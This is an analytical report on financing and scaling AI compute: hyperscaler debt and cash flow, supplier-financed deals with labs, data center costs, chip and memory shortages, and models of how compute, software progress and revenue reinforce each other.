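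In Epoch AI's analysis, Oracle's free cash flow had already turned negative, Amazon's was about to, and Microsoft's would not until 2028. Microsoft's date is later partly because the analysis leaves out equipment obtained through finance leases, which Microsoft uses more than the others do. The prediction for Amazon was right. Its free cash flow for the previous twelve months fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). By the end of September it was minus $42.4 billion, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

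S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) summarizes the rating agency's August forecasts for six companies. 智通财经's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026) reports on a December study by S&P's research division, S&P Global Market Intelligence, of what stock analysts expect from the five largest. The table compares both with other forecasts. "The five" are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

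| Forecast | Companies | Capital expenditure | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSet, July 2026 | The five | Over $690 billion in fiscal 2026, over $900 billion by fiscal 2028 | Free cash flow near or below zero in fiscal 2026, except at Alphabet and Microsoft |
| S&P Global Ratings, August 2026 | The five and SpaceX | Over $1.3 trillion by 2027 | Negative after investment at all six in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029 |
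| Moody's, November 2026, in 界面新闻 | The five and CoreWeave | $800 billion in 2026, over $1 trillion in 2027 | $644 billion after dividends in the year to June 2026 |
| S&P Global Market Intelligence, December 2026, in 智通财经 | The five | $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030 | Below capital expenditure in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028 |

The forecasts differ on when each company runs short of cash, partly because they cover different companies and costs, but all of them show the group needing outside money for some years. S&P Global Ratings' forecast of a recovery assumes that from 2028 revenue will grow faster and spending will grow more slowly. If either change comes late, the companies will have to borrow for longer.

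After the October results, analysts added $189 billion to the capital expenditure they expect from the five hyperscalers over fiscal 2026 to 2028, but only $102 billion to expected operating cash flow, or 54 cents for each extra dollar of spending. This ratio somewhat understates the return, since chips bought in 2028 will earn most of their income later. Still, on these estimates, the extra spending does not pay for itself within three years, and capital markets have to fund the difference.

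The five companies are borrowing to fill the gap. New debt rose from 9% of their capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to FactSet. Analysts expect the group's net debt (debt minus cash) to reach $311 billion in fiscal 2027, up from the $231 billion they expected in August. Their forecast for fiscal 2028 has doubled to $285 billion. These sums are modest for such profitable companies. FactSet puts total debt at no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization for every company except Oracle.

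These totals leave out the larger obligations. Moody's counts about $770 billion of adjusted debt at the five companies and another $2.8 trillion of commitments that its debt measure omits, including about $1 trillion for data center leases that have not started. In February, Moody's warned in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that even the disclosed lease figures depend on companies' judgments about the future. Guarantees are even harder to count. "It is safe to assume that there is more (debt) out there," Mark Habib of S&P told reporters in October, as quoted in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known* (Jones, 2026).

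So far, the rating agencies have acted only on the companies they consider most exposed. S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, and on October 30 it changed Meta's outlook from stable to negative. Habib saw no need for wider downgrades.

Much of the income behind these plans would come from the labs. Four of the hyperscalers have signed $2.5 trillion of contracts for services they have yet to deliver, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for about $998 billion of that, or 40%. The two labs' combined annual sales are about $118 billion, based on Anthropic's third-quarter pace and OpenAI's November run rate. If the contracts ran evenly over ten years, the annual payments would equal most of the labs' current annual revenue. The hyperscalers are therefore counting on the same future customers as Anthropic's lenders, but they need many more of them than the lenders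 do.

### When suppliers finance their customers

The labs' suppliers are often also their investors or guarantors. Broadcom guarantees debt that pays for chips it sells. Alphabet owns about 14% of Anthropic, designs those chips and guarantees the data center leases. Amazon invested billions in Anthropic, which committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI and is its largest cloud supplier. In Ohio, OpenAI is to rent an eight-gigawatt site full of Nvidia chips, and Nvidia is guaranteeing the lease, according to 冀.

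When a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products, critics call the arrangement circular financing. They worry that suppliers create their own sales, which then look like evidence of demand. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on the company's chips. If users later pay the lab $15 billion for what those chips produce, the chip company has advanced money that the lab went on to earn. If they pay only $3 billion, the chip company has booked $10 billion of sales to a customer that cannot afford to order again. The chip company's sales figures look the same in both cases until the users have paid.

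Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, call Broadcom's guarantee a risky way to increase orders. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of such guarantees in March 2026, but Nvidia was already using similar support to sell chips, as 张 reports. Broadcom had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash in May. It wants to finance more than 20 gigawatts of compute for the labs by 2028, which could mean up to $700 billion of chips. S&P judged the first guarantee mildly negative for Broadcom's credit, but twenty guarantees of that size would be more serious.

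Most of the labs' own revenue is real, in that it comes from outside customers. The weakness is the commitments, which are more than eight times the labs' combined annual sales and make sense only if those sales keep growing quickly.

Tobias Adrian, a special adviser to the head of the International Monetary Fund, warned in an interview reported by 冀 that AI companies have invested so heavily in one another that one company's lost profits could quickly hurt the whole industry. He added that many of these companies have borrowed a great deal, and that investors have borrowed more through funds and derivatives.

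The financing deals suggest how this would happen. If a large lab stopped paying rent, Broadcom or Google would have to pay its lenders. Thousands of racks might come up for sale at once, which would lower the price of used chips and so raise the cost of every guarantee. Broadcom would also lose orders for new chips, so each guarantor would have to pay most when its own business was weakest. Hyperscalers would lose contracted income, and their shares in the lab would fall in value. Moody's sees the risk passing to the banks and private credit funds that lend for data centers.

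One reply is that the chips have too many willing users for this to happen soon. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold. Moody's does not expect demand to weaken in 2027. FactSet reports that rents and resale prices have held up even for Nvidia chips released three to six years ago. This makes chips better collateral than their age suggests. If Anthropic had defaulted in mid-2026, other companies would probably have paid a good price for its racks.

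That protects lenders more against trouble at one lab than at all of them. Revenue can also grow more slowly than token use. If token use rises tenfold while the price per token falls by 80%, revenue only doubles. The labs also use much of their compute for research, partly paid for by investors, so some of the demand for chips would disappear if that funding did.

Epoch AI also replies that lenders accept the labs' risk directly. The B investors put $4.5 billion into the TPU deal without Broadcom's guarantee, relying on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the racks. Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. The deal shows that such lenders exist, but the B notes made up only 13% of the debt and cost much more, so it doesn't show that investors would have lent the full $34.5 billion without the guarantee.

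In the autumn, investors turned against weak borrowers but were still willing to fund the build-out as a whole. Bonds of smaller AI cloud companies fell sharply, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds reached 15%, according to a report cited in EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). Yet a week after Habib's warning, the banks and Blackstone announced the $63 billion for Anthropic. Strong companies across the bond market could also borrow at rates only slightly above the government's.

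Whether the AI boom is a bubble depends on the return on new data centers. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) divides investment booms into four phases: build, stretch, overshoot and digest. A boom turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. The study found in the summer that the AI boom was more intense than the dot-com boom but less fragile, because companies were paying with cash. The main risk it identified was that companies would shift to debt before the returns arrived, and the December figures show that this shift has started. Results from Epoch AI's GATE model suggest instead that the world is investing far too little. Both assessments could be right if AI's eventual value is enormous but arrives after the first loans fall due.

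### If lenders pulled back

Higher interest rates alone would have a limited effect on chip leases, because the debt lasts only five years and most of each payment goes to principal. Raising the rate on $30 billion from 5.75% to 8.5% would add less than 8% to the yearly payment, and even a rate of 15% would add only about 27%. Buildings take longer to pay off, so their cost depends more on the rate. Mark Zandi, Moody's chief economist, is more worried about rates. When yields on ten-year US government debt were at their highest since 2007, he said AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if rates stayed that high for more than a quarter or two. His concern makes most sense for companies that already have large debts they must keep refinancing.

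A complete stop in lending would be much worse. Moody's expects smaller cloud companies and AI developers to come under pressure first, since they depend most on outside money. Hyperscalers could keep building with their own cash. On Moody's figures, relying on that alone would cut their 2026 capital expenditure by about a fifth, leaving it far above the 2025 level. The effect on later growth would be larger, because spending that had grown 70% a year could then grow only as fast as operating cash flow, or about 23% a year on the recent trend. Spending would then double about every 40 months, instead of about every 16.

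Even so, compute would keep growing for a while, because lenders have already committed money for chips that will arrive in 2027. Installed chips also keep running regardless of who owns them. If a lab failed and its lenders lost money, a competitor could still rent its racks, perhaps at a lower price.

The change would affect the labs sooner. Anthropic could probably pay for its current compute out of sales, but OpenAI would have to raise prices, restrict free use or cut spending. Research is the easiest large cost for a lab to cut, because current customers would not notice for some time. Cutting it could protect this year's revenue, but the lab's next model would arrive later or be less of an improvement. Revenue would still fund more computing power, but each round of chip purchases would have to wait until customers had paid for the previous one.

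## How money becomes working chips and data centers

A company that has raised money still needs land, a power connection, a building and thousands of racks of chips before it can train or serve a model. Building the site usually takes about two years, and chips were scarce in 2025 and 2026.

### What a gigawatt costs

An American data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. The estimate is for a typical site that a hyperscaler owns, fills with Nvidia's GB200 servers and runs entirely on grid power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave an earlier figure of $44 billion. A data center with one gigawatt for the whole facility, including cooling, costs closer to $30 billion because it has less power for servers.

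To compare the purchase price with the running costs, Epoch AI spreads each purchase over its useful life and adds a return for investors. Each dollar spent on servers or networking then costs 24 cents a year, while each dollar spent on the building, which lasts longer, costs 13 cents. The whole site costs $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for 60% of that. These figures imply that roughly $21 billion of the original $38 billion goes to servers, $3 billion to networking, and $14 billion to land, the building and its power and cooling equipment.

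Electricity is a small part of the total cost. At 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71%, it costs about $0.6 billion a year. Leaving the finished site idle for a month would waste about as much in capital costs, so an owner can afford to pay far more than the usual price to get electricity sooner.

Labs mostly rent their compute. In an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host puts the rent that OpenAI and Anthropic pay at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt a year. An owner with costs of $8.5 billion would keep $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion of that, but the profit depends on how long the chips last. If the owner had to replace the computing equipment after three years, Epoch AI's estimate of the annual cost would rise to about $13 billion, and the owner would only break even at the highest of these rents. If the equipment lasted seven years,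 the cost would fall to $7 billion.

For leading chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Owners can still rent out older chips to serve customers. But leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a four-year-old chip uses nearly four times as much electricity per operation as a new one. An owner who couldn't get more power might replace working chips early to get more computing from the same site.

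### From order to operation

Gigawatt-scale data centers take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, though projects range from one to 3.6 years. They open in stages, so some chips start running well before the site reaches a full gigawatt. Epoch AI allows 150 days between the completion of the roof and first operation to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

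Chips can also sit unused after delivery. CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in May 2025, and had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. Because the industry is growing so fast, even a short delay leaves much of its computing power unused. Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if the average delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six, which would leave between a fifth and two-fifths not yet running.

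Some capital expenditure pays for computing capacity that will only come online in later years. Dylan Patel separates this setup spending from spending on chips that start running the same year. Axios gives data center leases and power contracts as examples of spending on future capacity. Part of what hyperscalers spent in 2026 will therefore add no compute until 2027 or later.

### Why compute grows faster than spending

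Hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing about 70% a year, but new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year because chips have improved. According to Epoch AI, the performance that an average dollar buys has risen 45% a year since 2023, or 49% after adjusting for inflation. Capital expenditure figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the 45% figure applies here. If buyers spend $100 billion on chips one year and $170 billion the next, they get about 2.5 times as much new compute in the second year (1.7 × 1.45).

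This arithmetic works only if spending on chips grows at the same pace as total capital expenditure, and it roughly has. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about $120 billion of chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63% after inflation.

Chips improve unevenly. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If spending grew 70% in a year, it would buy 1.8 times as much compute with a 6% improvement, and 2.2 times as much with the long-run improvement of about 30% a year. Epoch AI sees weak signs that growth in new capacity has slowed since 2024, but this may be a temporary slowdown between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026.

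Epoch AI also publishes higher growth rates, because it measures several different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far | About 3× | 2025 |
| OpenAI's data center power, in gigawatts | About 3× | 2024 and 2025 |
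| OpenAI's computing power, in H100-equivalents | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | Recent trend |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 |

The first row counts new chips, and the next two count the accumulated stock. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, it started the year at about 6.7 million and gained 13.3 million. If additions were 2.5 times as large in 2026, the industry would sell another 33 million and the stock would grow 2.7-fold to 53 million. If additions grew at the same rate in 2027, the stock would grow 2.6-fold. Growth in the stock therefore slows toward 2.5-fold a year as the surge of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold, becomes a smaller part of the history. Epoch AI's older figure of 3.3-fold growth includes that surge. Its *Data Insights* page gives 2.6-fold growth over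 a year in a November 2026 comparison, close to this calculation.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from these totals, but the omission hardly affects them. When the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of it. If growth stopped, the share of old chips would rise, and replacing them would eventually take up much of the spending.

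OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. Its compute spending grew threefold, so each dollar it spent on rent must have bought roughly a third more computing power each year. Anthropic may have gained less per dollar recently, because the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 and Anthropic relied heavily on expensive short-term contracts.

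H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak speed but leave out fast memory and fast links to other chips, which are also needed to run AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that, with these included, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Computing power for paying customers may therefore be growing considerably faster than H100-equivalents indicate.

### Shortages of chips and their parts

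More money buys more compute only if factories can produce it. If spending rose 70% and new compute grew 2.5-fold, the price of a unit of compute would fall 32%, but if new compute only doubled, the price would fall just 15%. A bottleneck weakens the revenue loop by keeping prices higher, so each dollar buys less compute. The GATE model includes an extra cost for building too fast. The 30% rise in rental prices suggests that in early 2026 demand outgrew supply by even more than in this example.

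An AI chip has three main parts that can run short. Logic dies do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies them with data, and advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced logic dies and does much of the packaging, with a method called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory.

In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. TSMC could make more AI logic by giving AI companies capacity that phone makers had used. Other customers used too little HBM and CoWoS packaging for this to work there, so increasing the supply of either required new capacity.

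Memory was probably the tightest limit by late 2025. A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in a 25-year career. Newer chips use more memory, and the four designers took nearly all the HBM produced in the second half of the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that all three suppliers were effectively sold out and that the shortage is likely to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, so paying for them doesn't guarantee quick delivery.

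The memory shortage has also changed the cost of making a chip. Memory rose from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. If memory prices kept climbing, performance per dollar would improve more slowly, and the same growth in spending would buy less compute. The 49% estimate ends in 2025, so it does not include any such effect in 2026.

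Packaging remained in short supply in 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC has reportedly considered raising its packaging prices by 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Packaging makes up 15% of the cost of a chip's components, so this would raise that cost by only 3%, which most buyers would gladly pay. Adding packaging lines is harder, because the equipment has lead times of at least seven to nine months (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). The figure in Chen's headline, 200,000 wafers a month, comes from market rumor.

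By the third quarter of 2026, advanced logic was also in short supply. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages in TSMC's two most advanced manufacturing processes and in packaging. Nvidia and Apple still had most of this capacity, but Amazon's chip designers had obtained more. AI companies could still outbid phone makers for logic dies, but they now had less to gain from it, and new chip factories take years to build.

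Supply still grew quickly through these shortages. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, double the computing power it shipped in the second quarter and more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. The number of chips rose 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful designs.

### Power, permission and export rules

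AI data centers in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but about half of France's and 90% of Britain's. This is one reason the largest sites are concentrated in a few countries.

A country with enough electricity overall can still lack it at a given site. A gigawatt connection may need new substations and transmission lines, and the grid operator has to check that the rest of the network can carry the load. Developers can avoid some of the wait by building their own generators, as Meta is doing with gas plants. This raises construction costs, but developers might accept that to avoid the losses from an idle site.

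Money helps less against local opposition. Residents may object to the noise, the water use or the effect on their electricity bills, and a council that refuses a permit can force the developer to start again elsewhere. A large company can spread this risk by planning more sites than it needs. Unless many places refuse at once, refusals probably delay individual projects more than they reduce the world's total computing power.

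Export rules mainly affect who gets the chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It extended the rules to Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and partly relaxed them later that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates that 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. When memory supply limits chip production, a memory stack that SK Hynix cannot sell to China can go into a chip for an American data center, so the world's total compute may barely change. Despite the controls, smugglers brought an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute.

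The evidence for 2025 and 2026 most clearly suggests that chip supply limits the world's total computing power, at first because of memory and packaging and later because of advanced logic as well. Power and permits can still determine when a particular site opens, and they would matter more if chip production caught up with demand.

### How long labs can outgrow the industry

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. OpenAI could grow faster than the world total because it used only a small part of that total. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic, together about 18% of the 16 million that were probably operating, by You's estimate. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI brings the five developers to 6.1 million, or 38%. Much of the rest runs systems that choose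 posts and advertisements, or serves smaller AI developers and other cloud customers.

You's term for this remainder is "headroom", because leading labs can keep growing faster than the industry by taking over compute that other companies would have used, which also lets them avoid some construction delays. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which added to Anthropic's compute but not to the world's. The data center has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

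In You's example, two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. In the table, the world total starts at 100.

| Year | Two labs | World | Labs' share | Everyone else | Everyone else's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 80 | – |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 27% | 220 | 2.8× |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 36% | 580 | 2.6× |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 47% | 1,420 | 2.4× |
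| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 63% | 2,980 | 2.1× |
| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 84% | 3,820 | 1.3× |

The labs' share grows by a third each year (4 divided by 3) and doubles in about two and a half years. Other users' compute can still grow at first, but by the fifth year it grows by less than 30%. Another quadrupling would take the labs to 81,920 in the sixth year, more than the world's 72,900. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest, the labs would exceed it during the fourth year. All five leading labs combined would also reach the limit sooner, because together they start with a larger share.

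The labs would probably slow down before reaching 100%. Meta earns money from the chips that select its advertisements and will not give them up cheaply, and Google needs many of its own chips. As the share of chips available to rent shrinks, the labs would have to pay more for each additional chip. The labs could also take longer to reach 100% if their demand weakened. OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn of 2026 make another fourfold expansion harder to justify, although its internal forecast was "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. At $38 billion a gigawatt, growing from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 12 would require about $380 billion of data centers.

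Once the labs' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need the whole industry to quadruple its compute each year. If chips kept improving by 45% a year, spending would have to rise about 2.8-fold annually. Starting from You's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.8 trillion in 2028, $7.6 trillion in 2029 and $21 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of the world's current annual output. You concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

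Otherwise, the labs' compute, one of the main inputs to better models, would grow more slowly. Progress would probably not stop, though. If world spending stopped rising after the fifth year of the example and chips kept improving at the same rate, the stock of compute would still almost double in the next year and grow about 1.7-fold in the year after.

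## What more compute buys, and how fast the loop can run

The effect of such a slowdown would depend on what labs gain from extra compute. They use it to train larger models, run more experiments, and let finished models do more work on each task. All three can give a lab better products to sell, which is the last step in the revenue loop.

### Training runs, experiments and thinking time

The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, takes a small part of a lab's research compute. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and 9.6% of it went to final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data (training material that other models generate), unreleased models, and basic research. Final runs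 account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Labs spend so much on experiments because results from small tests don't always hold at larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described software ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A lab with more compute can test more ideas, and at closer to full size. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents, a little less than Anthropic had at the end of 2025, could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

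Final training runs have grown partly by taking longer. Their duration has risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. This trend cannot continue for long, because beyond about nine months a developer would do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. After that, labs will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

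A lab can also use more compute each time someone uses a model. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute but gives better results on hard problems. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, on some benchmarks they improved on earlier models by as much as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, improved on its predecessors. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by starting from a smaller model and putting more effort into the later stages of training, where models learn to reason.

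### How much progress comes from compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the value of compute by comparing models that differ in little else. It uses two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. The paper compares their "time horizons", a measure developed by METR, a research group that tests AI systems and employs Becker. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%.

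A similar calculation for leading models uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that multiplying training compute by ten adds about 15 points. At that rate, the four-point gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra, is equivalent to a little less than a doubling of compute. The models compared also differ in their software, so some of the estimated 15 points may come from better methods rather than more compute.

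Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less training compute is needed each year to reach a fixed level of capability. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls 3.5-fold a year. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives a forecaster's estimate of 6.3-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

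Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The contributions of compute and software to effective compute add up on a logarithmic scale. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software accounts for 45% of progress on the 3.5-fold estimate, 55% on the 6.3-fold estimate and 60% on the tenfold estimate. Epoch AI's full range for software's share is about a third to nearly three-quarters.

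Better software also makes existing capabilities cheaper to sell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. After accounting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

A lab whose compute stopped growing would probably lose more of its progress than these percentages suggest, because some of the half that comes from software also depends on compute.

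By an earlier estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations responsible. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its improvements with older methods, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The combined gain from all the improvements they tested was less than tenfold.

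They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations of training and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 2023's much larger models, Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to Transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new algorithms may therefore have come from applying a few ideas with more compute.

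A simplified example from Cunningham and colleagues illustrates the problem. Suppose capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With both at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because compute is now the smaller number. Doubling compute to 20 then raises capability to 400. An analyst who divides capability by compute would see software efficiency double from 10 to 20, even though algorithm quality stayed at 1,000.

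The evidence for this is still thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusion concerns models trained with 100,000 times as many. Better data may explain much of the progress instead, since developers have moved from raw web text to carefully filtered and synthetic material. Epoch AI points out that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale.

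But finding better data and methods also takes experiments, and experiments take compute. It is hard to tell from past data how much these improvements depend on compute, because compute, research staff and software efficiency have all grown quickly at the same time. The clearest test would be a period in which one of them slowed while the others kept growing.

### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

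Whitfill and colleagues modeled the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. In their model, a lab's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. As ideas get harder to find, a lab has to keep expanding its experiments to maintain the same rate of improvement. Growth in the time horizon therefore becomes proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

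Some of the paper's figures show why the effect is so strong. Doubling training compute with fixed algorithms lengthens the time horizon by 37%. If doubling experimental compute also makes algorithms about 1.9 times as efficient in the long run, effective compute rises 3.9-fold and the time horizon lengthens by about 85%, with more than half of that gain coming from the better algorithms.

The forecast uses OpenAI's compute budget to 2030, as reported by the press in September 2025. Under that budget, compute would grow at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If the historical trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that success rate in 2033. An 80% success rate on the same tasks would come seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the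 progress toward them would happen after compute growth slows.

When human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns to compute would change the result more. The two model families show weak signs that each doubling of compute helps less than the last, and if this holds for frontier models, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

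All of these dates depend on one company's plans from late 2025 and on the assumption that research cannot speed up with a fixed stock of chips, which supporters of research automation dispute. The proportional relationship is more useful than the dates because it suggests that a funding or construction problem would also slow software progress, after a lag. If the revenue loop weakened, much of the progress that seems to come from researchers' ideas alone could therefore be lost.

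### A small model of the loop

Two equations illustrate how the links fit together. They use made-up values for the least certain quantities and treat the labs and the companies that build their data centers as one business.

dC/dt = H × k × R − d × C

R = A × C^e

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | The stock of working compute |
| dC/dt | The change in that stock per year (t is time in years) |
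| H | Compute bought per dollar, which rises as chips improve |
| k | Compute spending per dollar of revenue, including money from investors |
| R | Revenue per year |
| d | The share of compute that wears out or is retired each year (unrelated to the d's in dC/dt) |
| A | Everything else that affects revenue, such as wider adoption and software gains that need no extra compute |
| e | The percentage rise in revenue from 1% more compute, with A unchanged |

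The first equation adds new purchases and subtracts retired chips. The second turns compute into sales. Substituting the second into the first and dividing by C gives the growth rate of compute, g:

g = H × k × A × C^(e − 1) − d

Growth is steady only if g stays constant, and for that the product H × k × A × C^(e − 1) has to stay constant as well. Writing gH, gk and gA for the growth rates of H, k and A, the product grows at gH + gk + gA − (1 − e)g. Setting this to zero gives

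g = (gH + gk + gA) / (1 − e)

These are continuous growth rates, so a rate of 0.26 multiplies a quantity by exp(0.26), or 1.30, over a year. We use 0.26 for gH because chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year over the long run. Suppose that k stays constant, so gk = 0, and that e is 0.5. If gA is 0.40, meaning that revenue would grow 49% a year even with no added compute, then g = 0.66 / 0.5 = 1.32, so compute grows about 3.7-fold a year and revenue about 2.9-fold. If gA falls to 0.10, g is 0.72, so compute about doubles each year and revenue grows about 1.6-fold.

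gA could fall like this if most of the likely customers had already adopted coding agents and no comparable product followed. The loop would magnify the slowdown, because weaker sales would also pay for fewer chips.

Dividing by 1 − e accounts for going around the loop repeatedly. If e is 0.5, 1% more compute raises revenue by 0.5%, which eventually pays for another 0.5% of compute, then 0.25%, and so on. The total increase in compute approaches 2%. The table shows how quickly this effect grows with e.

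| e | Yearly growth of compute if gA = 0.40 | Yearly growth of compute if gA = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9× | 1.4× |
| 0.25 | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| 0.5 | 3.7× | 2.1× |
| 0.75 | 14× | 4.2× |
| 0.9 | 735× | 37× |

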